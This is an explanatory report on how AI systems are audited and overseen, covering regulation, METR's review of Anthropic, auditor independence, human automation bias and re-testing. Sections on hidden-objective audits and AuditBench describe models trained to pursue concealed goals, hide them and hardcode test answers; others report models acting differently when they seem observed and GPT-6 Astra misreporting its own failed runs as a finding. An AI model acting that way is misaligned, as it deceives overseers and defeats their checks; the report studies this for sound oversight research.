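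These figures mean that a hospital often can't tell from the public record whether a program has worked on patients like its own. They don't prove that the FDA approved devices without adequate evidence, because it may have seen more than it published. A test on stored images also doesn't show how doctors will respond to the program, which the Swedish trial of breast screening measured.

Software changes more often than the devices the FDA designed its routes for. To address this, Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022. In a plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes later without asking again. For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain a program for a new type of mammography machine, provided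 the new version finds at least 90% of the cancers in a stated set of images. A change outside the plan, or a version that fails the test, may need a new submission.

These plans move part of the check to an earlier date, before the new version exists. Their value depends on the tests, and a company that tries many versions can get past a weak one. If a version that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of appearing better, and the company tests 20 such versions on independent sets of images, the chance that at least one appears better is

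1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A good plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts, or require fresh data and a stricter test. It also has to specify what else the company must check. An update to Transpara changed which women's cancers the program flags, and checking only totals would miss such a change.

After launching a device, manufacturers have to report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused. They can recall a faulty device, and the FDA can order a recall if they refuse. This gives the FDA a power over medical software that American bank regulators do not claim under SR 26-2.

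### General-purpose models

A language model has no single intended use to validate it against, since the same model may write code, answer medical questions and read loan applications. Checks before release therefore focus on dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and on whether the model acts as its developers intend. A bank that builds a lending tool on the model still has to check whether the tool makes good lending decisions.

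Developers do most of these checks. They decide what to test, judge whether the results are good enough, and publish some of them in documents such as the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Government institutes also test models. UK AISI, for example, ran the exercise in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Its American counterpart is a Commerce Department division now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Government testers do not depend on AI companies for money, but they may come under political pressure.

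The European Union has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, makers of the most capable general-purpose models must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But companies do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model. The European Parliament notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested official standards for these models. The Commission points companies to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code does not give them the presumption of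 compliance that following a standard would.

California may go further. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents. Under their recommendations, the state would set minimum standards, and companies would have to submit to independent testing during training, development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). State officials could also order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system (Johnson, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

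These are proposals, but Newsom has already signed two narrower laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue an order the following week to help agencies prepare for the new legislation (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). Four lawmakers have drafted bills. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has called the recommendations a starting point and says he wants independent verification and "real shutdown authority" in law.

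The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls, and a committee of independent board members oversees the other three layers. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

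In December, the six signers (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed that each would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, each is supposed to have minimum internal standards in place and aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist, and a company could release a new model while they are still working. Under the accord, they also judge only whether the company's controls work, a narrower task than judging whether a model is fit for a particular use.

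### What METR could see at Anthropic

Outside checks depend heavily on the auditor's access and on what the company lets the auditor publish, as a recent example shows. In August 2026, Anthropic released a report on the risks of its models, including a part on AI that speeds up AI research. If each model helps to build the next, dangerous abilities could appear before regulators or the company have prepared for them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, examined that part and made its own estimate of the speed-up.

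Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the data included scores for unreleased models, although METR neither asked for nor received permission to try those models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

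Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true ratio of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR's access let it compare the public version of Anthropic's report with the private version, which nobody outside could have done. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private version's figures, METR calculated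 that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close to 2 Anthropic thought the factor might be.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. Anthropic's staff can use a model internally long before the public hears of it, so the review did not take place before anyone used the models.

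Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive, Brinsa reports.

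The published numbers alone don't show whether the factor had reached 2, because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also relied on the hidden evidence and its own judgement, and it wrote that readers had to depend on that judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Suppose 10 of 100 company risk reports contain a serious error. A good auditor who finds 6 of the 10 and never raises a false alarm would approve 94 reports, including 4 with a serious error. A compliant auditor would approve all 100. The chance that an approved report contains a serious error is therefore about 4% with the good auditor and still 10% with the compliant one. If both publish only their verdicts, a reader can't tell which chance applies to an approved report.

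In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One problem was a staff survey that was weak evidence about risk because of its small sample, wording and framing. Two public disagreements in six months are evidence that METR doesn't approve everything it reviews, though they don't show what it might have missed.

### Can the auditors be independent?

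Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company should give outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of its employees. He cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Anthropic began to do this with METR in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave six METR employees workspace and equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions.

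Working so closely with a company may make it harder to criticise. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo expects embedded auditors to go for drinks with the staff and become their friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. The contact auditors need may therefore also make them less critical. METR's fifteen interviews, which helped it understand what the numbers meant, would have been hard to hold without some contact with the staff.

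Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably bar many of METR's people from auditing Anthropic. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated somebody at the company would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job.

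Companies normally pay their own financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to keep the client happy. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Foundations and individuals provide most of its funding, and it has a small contract from the European AI Office. It does accept substantial free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The accord's six signers have promised to "hire" auditors, which suggests that most of them will pay for the work. The accord has no equivalent of California's register to set rules for independence.

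Gyges also objects that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away, and money does not solve that problem. The comparison with banking works against Amodei here, because a bank can't send a government supervisor home for findings it dislikes, but Anthropic could end METR's access. Under SR 26-2, a bank's challengers should have enough standing to get a model changed. METR clearly has expertise, and its criticisms are evidence of some independence, but its main power is to publish, and Anthropic can remove evidence from what it publishes. Amodei promised that the company would not redact a finding only because it was unfavourable, but Edwards still expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

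A fully independent auditor could still get misleading results, because models may behave differently when someone is testing them. In August 2026, the research group Transluce reported that leading models adapt to who the user appears to be. The differences were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers and reasoned longer with people who appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such samples can't warn people of new problems in advance. The two positions are compatible, and an auditor would do well to use both ordinary conversations and deliberate tests.

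Access to the model itself can also help an auditor. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) distinguishes audits that examine only inputs and outputs from those in which the auditor can inspect the weights, code and training data. Having the weights makes it easier, for example, to find out whether a user could train away a model's safeguards. Diakopoulos also stresses that an audit only produces information, and that somebody else has to act on it.

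Perhaps the most basic difficulty is that AI auditors have few standards to check against, whereas accountants can compare a company's books with rules their profession has refined for generations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that AI companies do not make standard claims about risk that others could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks evidence about risk should be public so that people can develop those standards. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which is discussing evaluation work with Anthropic, similarly says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

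This makes the redactions a bigger problem than they would be in accounting. When an auditor confirms that a company followed a well-known rule, outsiders can use that finding without seeing the working papers, but where no rule exists, they need to see the reasoning. Anthropic's reason for hiding some of it may be genuine, since details that help competitors move faster could increase the danger that Amodei wants to reduce. But the company is a poor judge of that trade-off because it also profits from secrecy. A regulator or another evaluator could read the hidden evidence in confidence and say whether METR's conclusions follow from it, giving the public a second opinion without revealing the details to competitors.

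Setting a standard too quickly can also go wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change much. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18, although some of the others may not have used such a tool.

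The audits mainly compare how often a tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group:

impact ratio = (selection rate for a group) / (selection rate for the most-selected group).

If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. This ratio is useful and an outsider can check the arithmetic, but it does not depend on whether the people selected are good at the job. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.

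## How well do reviewers catch faulty rules?

The bank in the loan example has two chances to stop the branch rule. An analyst may find out before launch that the rule depends on where people apply. Otherwise, a loan officer who sees a good customer refused may still overrule the decision. The analyst has to find an unknown pattern across many cases, while the officer has to notice, often within minutes, that one answer is wrong. Researchers have tested people and AI systems at both jobs by planting a fault and counting how many reviewers catch it. Many reviewers miss it, especially when nobody has told them what to look for.

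### Finding an unknown shortcut

Saliency maps and similar explanations have exposed some famous shortcuts, but often the people using them already suspected the shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well these explanations work when the reviewer has no such suspicion.

In one experiment they took hand X-rays used to estimate the age of children's bones and pasted a hospital's tag, "MGH", onto every image from a child who had not reached puberty. They trained networks on these images and measured how far each one relied on the tag:

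reliance = share of untagged images from other age groups that the network calls "pre-puberty" once the tag is added.

Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as faulty, and those below 0.1 as normal. Saliency maps highlighted the tag for faulty networks, but also for normal networks, which did not use it. A reviewer who trusted the maps would therefore have judged normal networks faulty too. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag, the maps were unreliable even for a reviewer who knew about the blur.

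The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge networks that identify dog breeds. Each person rated how likely they were to recommend a network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been warned about possible shortcuts. People saw the network's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction, or concept scores. A concept score measures how much a network's output depends on an idea that a person has chosen, such as stripes. The median ratings were:

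| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, maps and concept scores made people less keen on the faulty network, but only people who had both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected it. This is probably because a concept score can reveal a shortcut only if someone has thought to test for it, and the warning told people what to test. The warning also made people with concept scores less willing to recommend the normal network.

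*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) more optimistically argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. Its method compares explanations of networks that use a shortcut with explanations of networks that don't. The bank's analyst has only one network and no shortcut-free copy to compare it with, so the explanations may contain information that the analyst can't use.

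### A hidden objective

A language model's fault may appear only in certain conversations, which leaves a reviewer with even less evidence. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score highly with the program that grades answers during training, even when that program's scores were mistaken. They also trained the model not to reveal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

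Three teams, which had the model's weights and training data, found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The extra access evidently made the difference, but the result doesn't show how much the weights and the data each contributed. The data may have mattered most, since it included documents describing the scoring program's mistakes, which a team could search for. Reviewers of a real model would not necessarily find documents that describe its fault. Four teams are also a small sample, and none could repeat the exercise after learning the answer.

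### Automated auditors

Researchers can have AI systems repeat an audit as often as they like. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising the work of Anthropic's researchers but treating other people's work normally. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two kinds of training to discourage the model from confessing (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

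The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and listed ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts from another automated tester, Petri | 30.9% |
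| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In text completion, the audited model continues a piece of plain text instead of replying as an assistant, and its continuation may include things it has learned to keep out of its replies. When the auditor had to write its own text-completion prompts, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of those runs it never used text completion.

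The last two rows show that more information doesn't always help. Auditors that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and many of them used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri. The honesty tool made models report faults they didn't have, so the auditor followed false leads.

Tools that read a model's internal activity helped the automated auditors with some of the easier models but did slightly worse than plain chat on those trained more strongly against confessing. Unlike these auditors, the three successful human teams had access to training data, which fits the suspicion that the data was their main advantage.

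Reviewers also found clues more easily than they understood them. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. An internal tool detected features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which were a direct clue to this behaviour, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The people who saw saliency maps without a warning had a similar problem.

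The average of 35.5% hides large differences between faults. With chat alone, the auditor found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. For one model with a hidden hostility to AI regulation, it succeeded in only 1 of 16, although text completion with a helper raised that to 15. Repeating a weak audit is therefore less useful than it sounds. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five runs would find the fault with a probability of

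1 − 0.645⁵ ≈ 89%.

If one run has a 1 in 16 chance of finding a fault, five independent runs have about a 28% chance of finding it at least once (1 − (15/16)⁵), and somebody would have to sort through 50 guesses to find the right one.

Success also depended on how the model had been trained. Averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models taught with documents and given the weaker training against confessing, but 22.2% of the time on models taught with conversations and given the stronger training. In the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group's faults a naturally occurring fault would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues note that faults planted by narrow training may be easier to find than faults that develop more diffusely. Every model in the main test also had a planted fault, so the success rates don't measure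 how often an auditor would accuse a sound model. But the auditor, Haiku 4.5, was a small model even at the time of the tests, and a stronger one might use the same tools better.

### Overruling a readable model

The loan officer's job looks easier, because the officer can check the model's answer in a particular case against common sense. In four experiments with 3,800 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether a readable model helps further (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018).

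Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Some also saw the weights of a formula that used two of the facts, others saw the weights of a formula that used all eight, and the rest saw no weights. The first ten apartments in the test were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were much too high. A weighted sum can easily overprice such apartments because it adds the same amount for every bathroom, even when nobody needs another one.

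People who saw the two-fact formula were better at predicting the model's prices, so they had understood it. But they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than other people did, and those who saw either formula were worse at correcting the two bad prices. The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartments. When a later experiment added a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, the disadvantage essentially disappeared. People also did better when they had to make their own estimate before seeing the model.

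The participants were members of the public recruited online, and a specialist might understand a page of weights better. The result still shows that readability has limits. The pneumonia researchers were working as analysts when they used a readable model to find the asthma pattern before anyone relied on it, but a nurse with one patient and little time may get nothing from the same graphs.

### Doctors and wrong advice

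Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it in 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

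| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers therefore left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected. The table exaggerates the harm in one respect, because it compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a good commercial system's would be. That could have made readers more suspicious than usual, so it's hard to say which way it biased the result.

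A later study in *Radiology* supports the main finding. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images less. This suggests that many readers were searching less in the first place, rather than weighing the AI's answer against their own and deferring to it.

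Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 readings both with and without AI. The study had too few readers to overturn the mammography result. False alarms may also be easier to reject than omissions, because the AI marks a place that an expert can inspect.

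In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) studied a fault closer to the branch rule. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI help, the clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. A model with a planted shortcut, such as predicting pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw heat maps of what had supposedly influenced the biased model. The maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which should have made the clinicians suspicious, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference of about 2 points between the results with and without heat maps could easily be due to chance.

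Other experiments also find little benefit from simple explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a saliency map added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain was not statistically significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. An AI's suggestion strongly influenced them, but adding an explanation made no further difference. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations had affected them, so asking doctors is not a reliable way to find out whether explanations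 help.

These results are compatible with the Swedish trial, in which AI support helped radiologists find more cancers. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of cases alone, 90% with correct advice and 45% with wrong advice. If the advice is correct in a share p of cases, the doctor does better with it when

0.90p + 0.45(1 − p) > 0.80,

which is true for any p above about 78%. An AI that is right 95% of the time would raise the doctor's accuracy to about 88%, although the doctor would still fail to correct more than half of its mistakes. Good overall results don't prove that the human check is working. If the AI's errors are concentrated in one group of patients, as they were with Jabbour's planted shortcuts, the doctor's accuracy in that group could fall to 45% while the average still looked good.

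### Can requiring oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Drawing on earlier evidence of this kind, he argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight can legitimise a flawed system. Officials can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of whoever bought or built the algorithm.

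For example, if the bank launched the branch rule with a loan officer approving each decision, managers might feel less need to ask whether the rule was sound. The officer would see online applicants refused one by one, each with a plausible score, and would have no obvious reason to object to any single refusal.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all before it adopts one, and should produce evidence that its planned oversight works. Under the proposal, the public should be able to review the justification and the evidence.

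The usual reply is that poor oversight causes these failures, and that people do better with training, time and the authority to refuse. In line with this view, the EU's AI Act requires organisations to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The apartment experiments offer some support, since a note about unusual cases and a request for people's own estimates both helped, but these were changes to the task and involved no training.

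There is less evidence that training itself helps. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they learn how to use AI, but it reports a sign of overreliance in its own simulation. Doctors can also benefit more on average without catching more errors, as the calculation above shows.

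Reviewers need the authority to overrule a model in a real workplace, where an officer who keeps doing so may have to explain the delay to a manager. But participants in these experiments could reject any suggestion without consequences and still accepted many wrong ones, so a lack of authority can't explain their mistakes. Reviewing suggestions also takes time. In the eye-tracking study, readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more AI prompts, compared with 25 seconds on cases without any, and a clinic has to allow for that extra time with every patient.

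Automation bias may be weaker outside experiments that plant errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in ordinary clinics. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote. The result does make wholesale copying unlikely, but the analysis did not look separately at cases where the chatbot was wrong, so it can't establish that doctors would have noticed its mistakes.

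Modest changes to the apartment task removed a serious weakness, so Green's first objection is too strong if it means that people can never oversee an algorithm. But his demand for evidence is still justified. An organisation that believes its training works can test this by mixing known errors into past cases and counting how many its reviewers catch.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI companies already use models to review other models' work. Models don't get tired or worry about a manager, but their work can still fall short of what an experienced person would accept. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

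A model can miss faults in its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round, which GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the write-up might have believed that finding.

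Models also tend to favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater ability did not reduce this self-preference and sometimes came with more of it. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, models that screened résumés consistently favoured ones they had generated over ones written by people or other models, even when the researchers controlled for quality. An applicant could therefore gain an advantage by using the same model as the employer. The impact ratios in New York's audits would reveal this only if some groups of applicants used that model more than others.

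Models can also be weak judges when they are not comparing their own work with a person's. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 had generated all the proposals, and experienced researchers had supplied the preferred answers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The margin of error on the 60% is about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from random guessing. The test treats the researchers' opinion as correct, which would penalise a model with better judgment than theirs, but the scores provide no evidence that this happened.

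Adding reviewers helps less if they tend to miss the same faults. If one reviewer misses 30% of faults and a second, independent reviewer also misses 30%, together they miss only 9%. If the second is a copy of the first and misses the same faults, they still miss 30%. A company that uses one model to write a rule, review it and grade the review could therefore get little more assurance from all three steps than from one.

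A model's preference for its own work biases its reviews most when they are a matter of opinion, and less when a suspected fault can be tested. If a model suspects that a lending rule depends on where the application was made, the bank can change the location and see whether the decision changes. The result will be the same whichever model wrote the rule.

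## What does re-testing find that the first test missed?

Re-testing can expose faults that nobody suspected, but only if something relevant differs from the first test. People can test the rule again on the same cases, on slight variations of them, on new cases from the same source, or on cases from elsewhere (external validation). They can also monitor the rule in use. The branch rule from the loan example would do well on some of these re-tests and badly on others.

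| Re-test | What it can reveal | Result for the branch rule |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs and close variants | Answers that change by chance or with small changes to the case | Same answer on every run, but a different one if the place of application changes |
| Fresh cases from the same source | A score that luck or repeated testing has inflated | About 90% accuracy again |
| External validation | Relations that do not hold elsewhere | About 50% accuracy at a similar bank without branches |
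| Monitoring in use | Rare failures, and changes after launch | Approvals fall from half of applicants to none when the branches close |

Simply counting approvals would alert the bank on the first day, even without any new repayments to check.

### Getting the same question right every time

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how often this happens on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They used 136 questions and three close variants of each, with, for example, different names or a different layout. They gave each of 18 models all 544 versions six times.

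On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers then calculated how often a model would be right in all 16 runs, four on each of four versions of the question. The five models averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

If a model is right in c of its six runs on one version, the chance that four runs picked from the six are all right is

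C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four runs from c. This gives 100% for six right answers, 33% for five and 7% for four. The researchers multiply the results for the four versions, so a single wrong answer in 24 runs cuts a model's score on that question to a third. Small differences therefore grow quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure, although 4.4 of those points came from refusals to answer, which counted as failures.

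If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 runs right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models did much better because their errors were concentrated in a few versions. On average across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from versions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from versions it sometimes got right.

Repeating a question reveals inconsistent answers, but finding a consistent failure that the original wording doesn't trigger requires testing variants of the question. On one question about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which got wrong answers in 78 of 108 runs. The other three versions got only 11 wrong answers in 324 runs combined. A tester who used only one of those three would have concluded that nearly all the models could do the task.

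Kelly and colleagues kept only questions and variants that at least one of several earlier models had answered incorrectly, so the results don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions. They also don't prove that people are more consistent than models. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but each person had only one attempt and did not see the variants.

### What a clean record proves

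Suppose a rule makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent cases. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The failure rate is therefore below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, the same 3/n limit as in the breast-screening example. A single failure in the 3,000 cases would raise this limit to about 0.16%.

A model that made no mistakes on *Humanity's First Exam* would have 3,264 right answers (544 × 6), which is enough for the 0.1% limit only if the answers are independent. If a model always gets a given version right or always gets it wrong, the repeats add no information, so the tester has 544 cases and the limit is about 0.6%. If the model also always got the four versions of a question all right or all wrong, there would be only 136 cases and a limit of 2.2%. Among the 12 best models, failing one version only weakly predicted failing the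 others, so the 2.2% is probably too pessimistic.

The limit also applies only to cases like those tested, so 3,000 correct decisions from before the bank's branches closed could not be used to set a limit on how often the branch rule would fail afterwards.

### How a test set wears out

Developers often test many rules on the same cases and keep the best one. Suppose a team has 100 rules, each of which would be right about 90% of cases in the long run, and scores them all on the same 1,000 cases. The scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

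√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.95 percentage points.

If the rules make their mistakes independently, the highest of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 92.4%. The team might report that figure in good faith, but the winning rule would score about 90% on 1,000 fresh cases. No rule has seen the answers, and the test was fair to each rule on its own. The reported figure is too high because the team used the same scores to choose the winner.

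Automated searches are more likely to fit the scoring data too closely because they can try so many candidates. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn of this risk in *CVEvolve*, which describes a system in which a language model writes and improves programs for processing scientific images. After each round, the system can have a separate agent test the new program on hidden data and then remove those data from the workspace. In their experiments, the hidden scores helped to identify programs that worked better on new images than later, over-optimised ones.

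However, choosing a program by its score on hidden data starts to make that data less reliable as a test too. The reported score should come from further cases that played no part in the choice. Google has published 112 of the 544 versions in *Humanity's First Exam* and kept the other 432 private, which prevents developers from training on those. A company could still release whichever of its models happened to score best on the private versions.

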